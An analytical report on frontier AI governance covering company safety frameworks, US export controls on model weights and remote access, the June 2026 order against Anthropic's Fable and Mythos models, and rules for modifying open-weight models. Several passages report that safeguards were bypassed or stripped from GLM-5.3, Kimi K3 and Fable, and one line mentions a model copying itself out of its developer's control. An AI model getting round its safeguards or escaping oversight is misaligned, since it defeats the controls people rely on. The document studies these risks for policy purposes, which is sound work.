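Most capability thresholds are also vague, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help would count. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantitative thresholds. The clearest numbers concern AI that speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's tests is whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Meta uses benchmark scores for some cyber risks but discloses no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

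A vague threshold can still lead to action. Based on its own tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. An outsider would find it hard to check a similar conclusion that a model was below the threshold.

Companies have also made some commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models if it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm and keeps its own safeguards more protective than theirs. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits to some of those recommendations only if other developers do the same. One reviewer for the Future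 of Life Institute wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's stated reason for the change, given in its policy, is that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but it weakens the case for treating several frameworks as separate layers of defence, because if each company can relax its safeguards because others have, one company's decision can weaken them all.

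### Risks that cross categories or develop slowly

Most frameworks sort risks into categories and set thresholds for each. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this approach leaves out risks that cross categories or fit none of them. It finds no explicit trigger or response plan for four examples: a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory; AI agents that commit or assist crimes on a large scale; a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself; and serious psychological harm to vulnerable people after long use of a model.

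These are examples rather than a systematic test, and the frameworks may partly cover some of them. OpenAI's cyber threshold could apply to the model used against the laboratory. But the threshold concerns what the model can do, and would not settle whether the developer, the laboratory or a health authority should act once the safety systems had failed. The model that copied itself would fall under autonomous replication, which OpenAI lists only as a research category and is still developing tests for. Mengesha is mainly concerned with the lack of planning between organisations and proposes a shared registry of response plans.

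Criminal agents and psychological harm raise a different problem, because the damage may build up through many small cases that a general rule can exclude. Meta's framework, for example, considers only outcomes that are catastrophic, new, plausible and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Psychological harm that develops over months of conversation could fail the last condition even if it eventually affected millions of people. Large-scale fraud is more likely to be covered, since an earlier version of Meta's framework listed widespread economic damage from scams among its catastrophic outcomes.

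The 2026 revisions made only limited progress on risks that nobody has yet listed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic specifies no measures for finding new risk areas before it releases a model, although it consults experts and monitors models after release. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other areas need attention, and Meta does threat modelling to look for new risks. Scoring studies have a similar weakness, because they can cover only the risks on their lists. The 21-instrument comparison, for example, had no subcategory that properly fitted autonomous agents or international crises caused by AI.

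## Legal analysis: model weights and remote access

A scoring study can show that a document mentions cyberattacks or stolen weights, but whether the law covers a particular case depends on narrower questions, such as whether anyone has exported anything. That question became urgent in June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models and the company switched them off worldwide.

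Other people can gain access to a model's abilities in several ways. The developer can send them the weights or publish them, or a thief can copy them. Without the weights, a foreign user can still run the model remotely or get a dangerous answer from it. A rival can also collect many of the model's answers and train a new model on them, a technique called distillation.

US export law consists mainly of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers both. They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The table compares these export rules with security law, meaning laws against breaking into computers and duties to protect them.

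| How the capability leaves | What US export law reaches | What security law reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights abroad | Restricted destinations, recipients and uses; no listing for weights as such | Little, unless the recipient has its own security duties |
| A thief copies the weights | The same limited rules, which a thief will ignore | The break-in is a crime; duties to prevent it vary |
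| The developer publishes the weights | Nothing, because published material is exempt | Nothing |
| A foreign user runs the model remotely | Disputed; BIS long held that this is not an export | Only what the user does with the model, such as a break-in |
| The model gives a dangerous answer | Answers containing controlled technical information, with little guidance | Only what the user does with the answer |
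| A rival distils the model | Disputed; no rule addresses it directly | Stolen accounts, perhaps; otherwise mostly a matter of contract |

### The export rule for weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first export classification for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The classification, 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. California, New York and Illinois later chose the same threshold. BIS focused on weights because a competitor can often find or work out a model's architecture and supporting code, while producing new weights takes a huge amount of computing.

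A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. An exception covered companies based in a few trusted countries. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), these companies had to keep the weights out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and store them in a facility that met specified security guidelines. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad in a data centre with controlled American chips, and fine-tuning those weights did not remove the control.

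Exporters never had to comply with the rule. It gave them until 15 May 2025, and until January 2026 for the security guidelines, but on 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The classification stayed in the regulations, unused, until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

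General export rules still apply to weights, so a developer could not freely send them to a Chinese military intelligence agency. But no current rule requires a licence to export a frontier model's weights specifically because of what the model can do.

### Published weights

The Diffusion Rule would not have affected open-weight models even if BIS had enforced it. The export regulations exempt published information and software, meaning material that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Controlling what anyone can already obtain would achieve little and interfere with research and public debate. Under this exemption, though, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could have published them worldwide without one.

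Companies outside the United States also publish weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights later that month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the testers did. US export controls can make it harder for Moonshot to obtain chips, but they do not stop it from publishing weights.

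### Remote use

BIS took the view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not export it. An American company could let foreign customers use software on its own server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley explains this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

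The rules for foreign nationals inside the United States lead to much the same result. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. On this reading, if an engineer from India who works in Texas has the password to a folder of controlled chip designs, the employer has released nothing until the engineer sees the designs. Someone who uses an AI model remotely sees its answers but never its weights or source code.

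Congress has considered changing this. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports. The House version defines remote access broadly, as a foreign person's use of an item through a network, and includes negligent as well as deliberate access (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and was still pending at the end of June. The Senate's version focuses on cloud infrastructure, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises its definition of that term as too narrow.

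Either version would require further action by BIS. The House bill would give it authority over remote access to controlled items, but BIS would still have to decide which models to control. It has just removed its only classification for model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted one kind of remote access in November 2026 without waiting for the Act. The rule that removed the weights classification also requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a measure about chips and servers.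 Wiley's lawyers conclude that it narrows the old position on remote access but does not overturn it. A Chinese company that rents thousands of American chips in Malaysia may therefore trigger a licence requirement, but no general rule yet covers its use of an American model over the internet.

### Harmful answers

Export law applies more clearly to a model's individual answers. If an answer contains the information needed to build a missile guidance system, the legal definitions apply whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this argument for the Export Administration Regulations and for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department uses to control military technology.

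The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in the arms regulations. The Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions and did not try to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the tests do not show that a reader could use them to make a working weapon.

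The exemption for published information covers many model answers, since models learn largely from public text. It is less certain to apply when a model combines scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. A reply to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

The company that runs the model is most likely the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company may still be liable if a user tricks the model. But the company can hardly check every answer for compliance. Experts can need hours to classify a single document, and whether an export is allowed also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. When the article appeared, neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance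 on what companies must do to comply.

The problem also arises inside AI companies, which employ many foreign nationals. These employees may use models before the company has added the usual safeguards, and if a model gives them controlled information, that could be a deemed export. Universities and defence firms already have an established remedy for such risks, in the form of plans for logging access and for screening and training staff.

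### Distillation

Distillation fits these categories badly. A rival might send a model millions of ordinary questions about programming and mathematics and train its own model to give similar answers. No single answer has to contain controlled information, and the weights never leave the developer's server, but the rival still gains some of the original model's ability. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

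The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a release of its technology because distillation is possible. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from its object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a release.

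The analogy holds for the current text, though it does not show that the text is wise. Distillation can be automated at scale, and even a poor copy may be useful. Laws against computer intrusion offer little help when a customer opens an account and receives the answers the service is meant to give. The developer can close the account or sue for breach of its terms, but a lawsuit is a weak threat against a company in another country.

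### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a selected group of users. It later released Fable, which had the same underlying capabilities but stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and those on the company's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, adds that it threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

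The letter was an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public consultation. The government had often used such letters against sales of chip technology to China. These letters usually name particular customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains, but this one covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal authorities for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

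Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning, including some that had been using the models to defend their networks. European politicians complained of an American "kill switch". *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), sent on 18 June, called the government's action a significant new use of export authority and asked how it would affect the wider industry.

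On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Three days later Lutnick partly lifted the control. Named "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, as could the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. On the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a published order.

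The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court has decided whether the order was lawful.

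### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that it had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the weakness was serious enough to make the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out this account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

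In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed nearly all of it and described the weakness as narrow. The company said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which it found other public models could also discover. It also said that government bodies and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would in time, but argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow weakness would stop almost every new release.

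Both accounts are hard to check because both parties had an interest in the outcome and most of the technical evidence is private. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive. A single-source report suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with the company.

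Part of the disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. Anthropic argues on the basis of added risk that a control on Fable achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another model. Hoefer contrasts this with a rule based only on whether a model has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. Such a rule is easier to administer and does not require regulators to wait until a capability has spread. It could also apply to nearly every frontier model. The letter did not show which test the government had used, so other developers could not tell from it whether their own models might face a similar order.

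### Whether access is an export

Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis, but the argument differs for weights, answers and access. Weights fit the definition of technology best, but they stayed on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected only foreign employees who worked with them directly, including some the company might have needed to fix the safeguards. Specific answers could also count as technology if they helped someone develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to block such answers.

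The Harvard Law Review essay argues that even this does not justify the order. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which turned out to concern the two models themselves. The letter mentioned no particular answers and identified no controlled item that the models would help someone develop. Answers that nobody has requested yet are at most potential access, and BIS had said that potential access was not a release.

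The choice of section 744.22 is also a problem because the section applies to particular countries, and nobody had previously used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. An ordinary Fable user in Canada needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's lawyers do accept that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

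The best evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access is its advisory opinions, because they are its own reading of its rules and companies have relied on them for years. Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that Congress would hardly need to grant a power BIS already had. The Act is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt and only one chamber has passed this one.

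Based on the published material, the argument that access is not an export is stronger, at least for ordinary customers. The government has a better case on staff who handle weights and on answers that contain controlled information, but neither point would have justified what the letter required.

Other federal powers would not have fitted much better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, which suggests sanctions law can reach remote use. But that law protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter. A separate order on foreign threats to communications technology was written for imports. The June order is therefore a clear example of a stretched rule. Officials believed a released model posed an urgent risk, but no statute gave anyone the power to stop the release, so they used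 the most closely related law that worked quickly.

It also runs against Buzbee's prediction that regulators will leave a shared problem alone. An agency did step in, and suffered considerable political damage for it, but it lacked a rule that fitted the problem.

### The bureau that restricts and the centre that tests

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

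CAISI tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main developers. It has the technical knowledge but cannot restrict a model. That power belongs to BIS, which relies on others for technical knowledge. This division can work if it is clear what follows from a bad test result. Hoefer points out that no published standard links test results to restrictions, so neither a developer nor the public can tell which result would lead to which restriction.

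The order, which disabled two models around the world, also skipped a check that applies to ordinary licences. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, which can cover a single shipment of chips, but Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters do not need their approval.

Kessler expected the government to write more rules for releases and, in the meantime, pointed to the voluntary framework in the executive order of June 2026. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. This makes the framework less voluntary in practice. It may close part of the gap for large American developers, which have much to lose from a sudden shutdown. But it depends on officials being willing to send another letter whose legal basis no court has tested.

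### Who must protect the weights from theft

Nearly everyone agrees that model weights should be protected from theft, since a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The Diffusion Rule's storage guidelines would have set a federal security standard for weights, but only for copies sent abroad under the exception. Now that the guidelines have been removed, the duty to secure weights depends on other rules.

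Company commitments to protect model weights came first. Developers that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to keep unreleased weights safe. As with other voluntary commitments, each company decides how much protection is enough.

SB 53 makes part of this binding. A large frontier developer's framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect its unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, whether by outsiders or by its own staff. The Act sets no minimum standard. A developer could prepare for ordinary criminals but not for a foreign intelligence service, describe this honestly, and probably comply. (Whether it must report a theft is a separate question, which depends partly on whether anyone has been hurt.)

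European law is more demanding. The AI Act requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also state which attackers their security should withstand, including outside groups and insiders, and put suitable measures in place. These commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. If the measures are inadequate, the AI Office can order improvements, which no US state authority can do under SB 53.

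General cybersecurity law does less to protect model weights. NIS2 may apply to a developer that also operates a cloud service or data centre, but it has no specific standard for weights. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act places no duty on the victim of a break-in. Trade secret law gives companies an incentive to secure their weights, because they can sue over stolen secrets only if they took reasonable steps to protect them. But courts judge whether those steps were reasonable by the secret's commercial value, and a developer's losses may be far smaller than the harm a stolen model could do to others.

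A California company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $400 million a year would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one, so the law would not require it to have a framework or state its security practices. Export law would limit to whom it could send the weights, but if the company does not sell in Europe, no rule described here would require it to secure them.

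## Legal and technical evidence on models modified by third parties

Export law exempts a model's weights once the developer has published them, and anyone with enough computing power can then change the model. A downstream modifier might fine-tune it to summarise customer complaints, or to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the new version helps someone attack a hospital's network, the original developer can argue that it released a different model, and the modifier that the ability was already there. The EU and the US states deal with this problem mainly by measuring compute.

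### The one-third rule in the EU

The AI Act's duties fall on a model's provider. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, on who has to comply. PYMNTS quotes the Commission as saying that not every modification needs to make the modifier a provider. The modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

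A modifier often cannot know the original model's training compute. Freshfields explains that a modifier who cannot estimate it either should use a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 if it does not.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a modifier that crosses the one-third threshold has duties only for its modification. A firm that gives a model a great deal of extra medical training would therefore have to document that training but not the original developer's. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original provider may still have duties too. The one-third threshold does not apply to the original provider's later fine-tuning, which counts as part of the same model however large it is.

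Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) takes far less compute than the threshold for becoming a provider. An annex to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) covers how to estimate compute from a model's architecture or from the hardware. A common estimate based on architecture is six operations per parameter for each token in the training data. The fine-tuning therefore takes about 6 × 7×10^10 × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^19 operations. If the original model took 10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or about 80,000 times the compute for the fine-tuning. The modifier would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens to reach it. Even a third of 10^23 operations is about 800 times the compute in this example.

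The difference in cost is just as large. If a chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second rents for $4 an hour, the fine-tuning costs less than $50, while a third of 10^25 operations costs about $3.7 million.

The threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 6.7 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the level at which the EU's full set of duties begins. The rule is therefore least likely to apply to people who modify the largest models.

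The one-third figure reasonably separates companies that continue a model's training on a large scale from ordinary customers who adapt it, but it is a poor guide to whether someone has removed a safeguard, because doing so can make a model much more dangerous with little computing. The Commission could argue that a small modification of this kind significantly changes the model's systemic risk and so makes the modifier a provider. The guidelines are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* notes, and the figure is only indicative. But the Commission would be departing from its own published figure, on which a modifier could say it had relied. The Commission could also revise the figure without amending the Act.

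### Who is a frontier developer in the US states

*California SB 53* (2025) has no separate rule for third parties who modify a model, so whether it covers them depends on two definitions. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that threshold.

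Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends less than $50 fine-tuning it with another 4.2 × 10^19. The original compute may count toward the company's total, because SB 53's definition of a frontier model includes the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out. The company would then be a frontier developer. But the law may count only the company's own compute, because a frontier developer is someone who "has used" the necessary amount. The company would then have to use about 2.4 million times as much compute to qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, but this does not settle whether one person must have done all of it.

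Counting only the modifier's own compute fits the text better. The words "the person has used" would have little purpose if someone else's operations counted toward the modifier's total. The Legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If the original developer's compute counted, a retailer with $2 billion in revenue that adapted a very large open model for its help desk would become a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Even if only the modifier's own compute counts, the rule about preceding models still stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its own training into stages.

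But under this interpretation, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another modifies it with 3 × 10^25 more. The modified model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which exceeds the threshold, but neither company used that much. SB 53 places its duties for frontier models on frontier developers, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report or report an incident. In the EU, the second company would become a provider, because it used more than a third of the original compute.

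The New York State Senate's amending bill has the same two definitions and so the same ambiguity. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, so a university group there could modify a model for a study without resolving that ambiguity. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Illinois also counts both the original run and later fine-tuning, so someone who modifies a model and is not covered by one of these laws will probably not be covered by the other two.

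Earlier legislation in California and New York dealt with derived models more directly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original act covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment removed that rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

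The table compares these thresholds with the example of a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Rule | Compute that brings a modifier under it | Multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original model trained with 10^25 operations | More than 3.3 × 10^24 | 80,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown and no systemic risk | More than 3.3 × 10^22 | 800 |
| California's vetoed SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10^25, on a covered model | 700,000 |
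| State laws, counting only the modifier's own compute | More than 10^26 | 2.4 million |
| State laws, if the modifier inherits the original compute | Any material modification of a model already above 10^26 | Less than 1 |

The original developer has clearer duties, at least before release. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A large frontier developer that plans to publish weights should therefore consider what modifiers might foreseeably do with them when it assesses catastrophic risk. After release, it must still report critical safety incidents it discovers, but it cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of weights that leads to injury or death, but this probably excludes changes to a model that the developer has invited everyone to modify.

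Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based. That would include a Chinese company with a model above the threshold, although a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in China. The firm also cites forecasts of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the legal position of third parties who modify such models is likely to matter more often.

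### What modifiers have to work with

The risk from modification depends partly on how capable the available models are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the American testing centre, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

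The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps, and Kimi K3 completed 17. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The testers gave each model initial access and limited it to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt, and the testers concluded from this that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

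Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate path for the attack. The testers also ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The results are therefore a starting point for judging modified versions, but a version trained specifically for hacking might do better.

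More capable open models soon followed. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's leading cyber capabilities may be available without the same safeguards.

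### How easily safeguards come off

Users of a published model can remove its safeguards. In a report of 20 November 2026, the chairs of two House committees wrote that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). On the assumptions about chips used above, $3,000 buys about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the computing someone would have to use to modify a model trained with 10^25 operations before they counted as a provider in the EU. The chairs' foreword gives the cost without describing a test behind it, so it is better evidence of what officials believe than of how well the method works.

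An attacker may not need to modify the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and has an interest in the comparison. The British and American testers, who had no such commercial interest, also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

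If a model's original safeguards are this weak, removing them adds little danger, and a rule for modifiers would prevent little harm. Modification would matter much more if a company published a model with strong safeguards, or if modifiers made a model much better at something dangerous. There is much less public evidence on either case than on the weakness of the original safeguards.

The House report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. The attacks did harm, but they are limited evidence about the risks of modification because the attacker could have used the model as released.

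### American companies and Chinese models

Much of the modification by American companies is more ordinary. The House committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as case studies in a seven-month investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another is a fine-tuned model that summarises support cases. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) noted in April that Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot.

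The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a letter to DoorDash in which the chairs acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. Some government departments have banned Chinese models, but private companies were free to use them as of July 2026, according to a CNBC report on Slashdot. Bot Mutiny found no accusation of lawbreaking against any of the three companies in the parts of the report it reviewed.

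The House report found that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one, so there may be no invoice or contract to show the connection. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw in the original model, its developer may not know which businesses to warn.

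*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. One is an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make the warning easier to give. The chairs also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their main concerns are dependence on China and hidden weaknesses in its models. A ban based on where a model comes from would not cover an American open-weight model whose safeguards someone had removed.

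### The case against duties on every modifier

Open weights have considerable benefits. Researchers can examine a model directly, and a hospital can run one on its own servers without sending patient records to another company. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people secure their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to countries without frontier developers, as part of a hedge against losing access to American models. A government can't switch off a copy that already runs in another country's data centre. Losing access has been a practical concern since the order of June 2026 cut off users of Fable and Mythos worldwide.

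There are also a great many modified models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as reported by longform.social. If the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit split these evenly, each would have about 2,800 to check. Most are probably translation tools, chatbots and experiments. Regulators would learn little from requiring catastrophic risk assessments for such models, and the requirement could drive away students and small companies while people who wanted to misuse a model ignored it.

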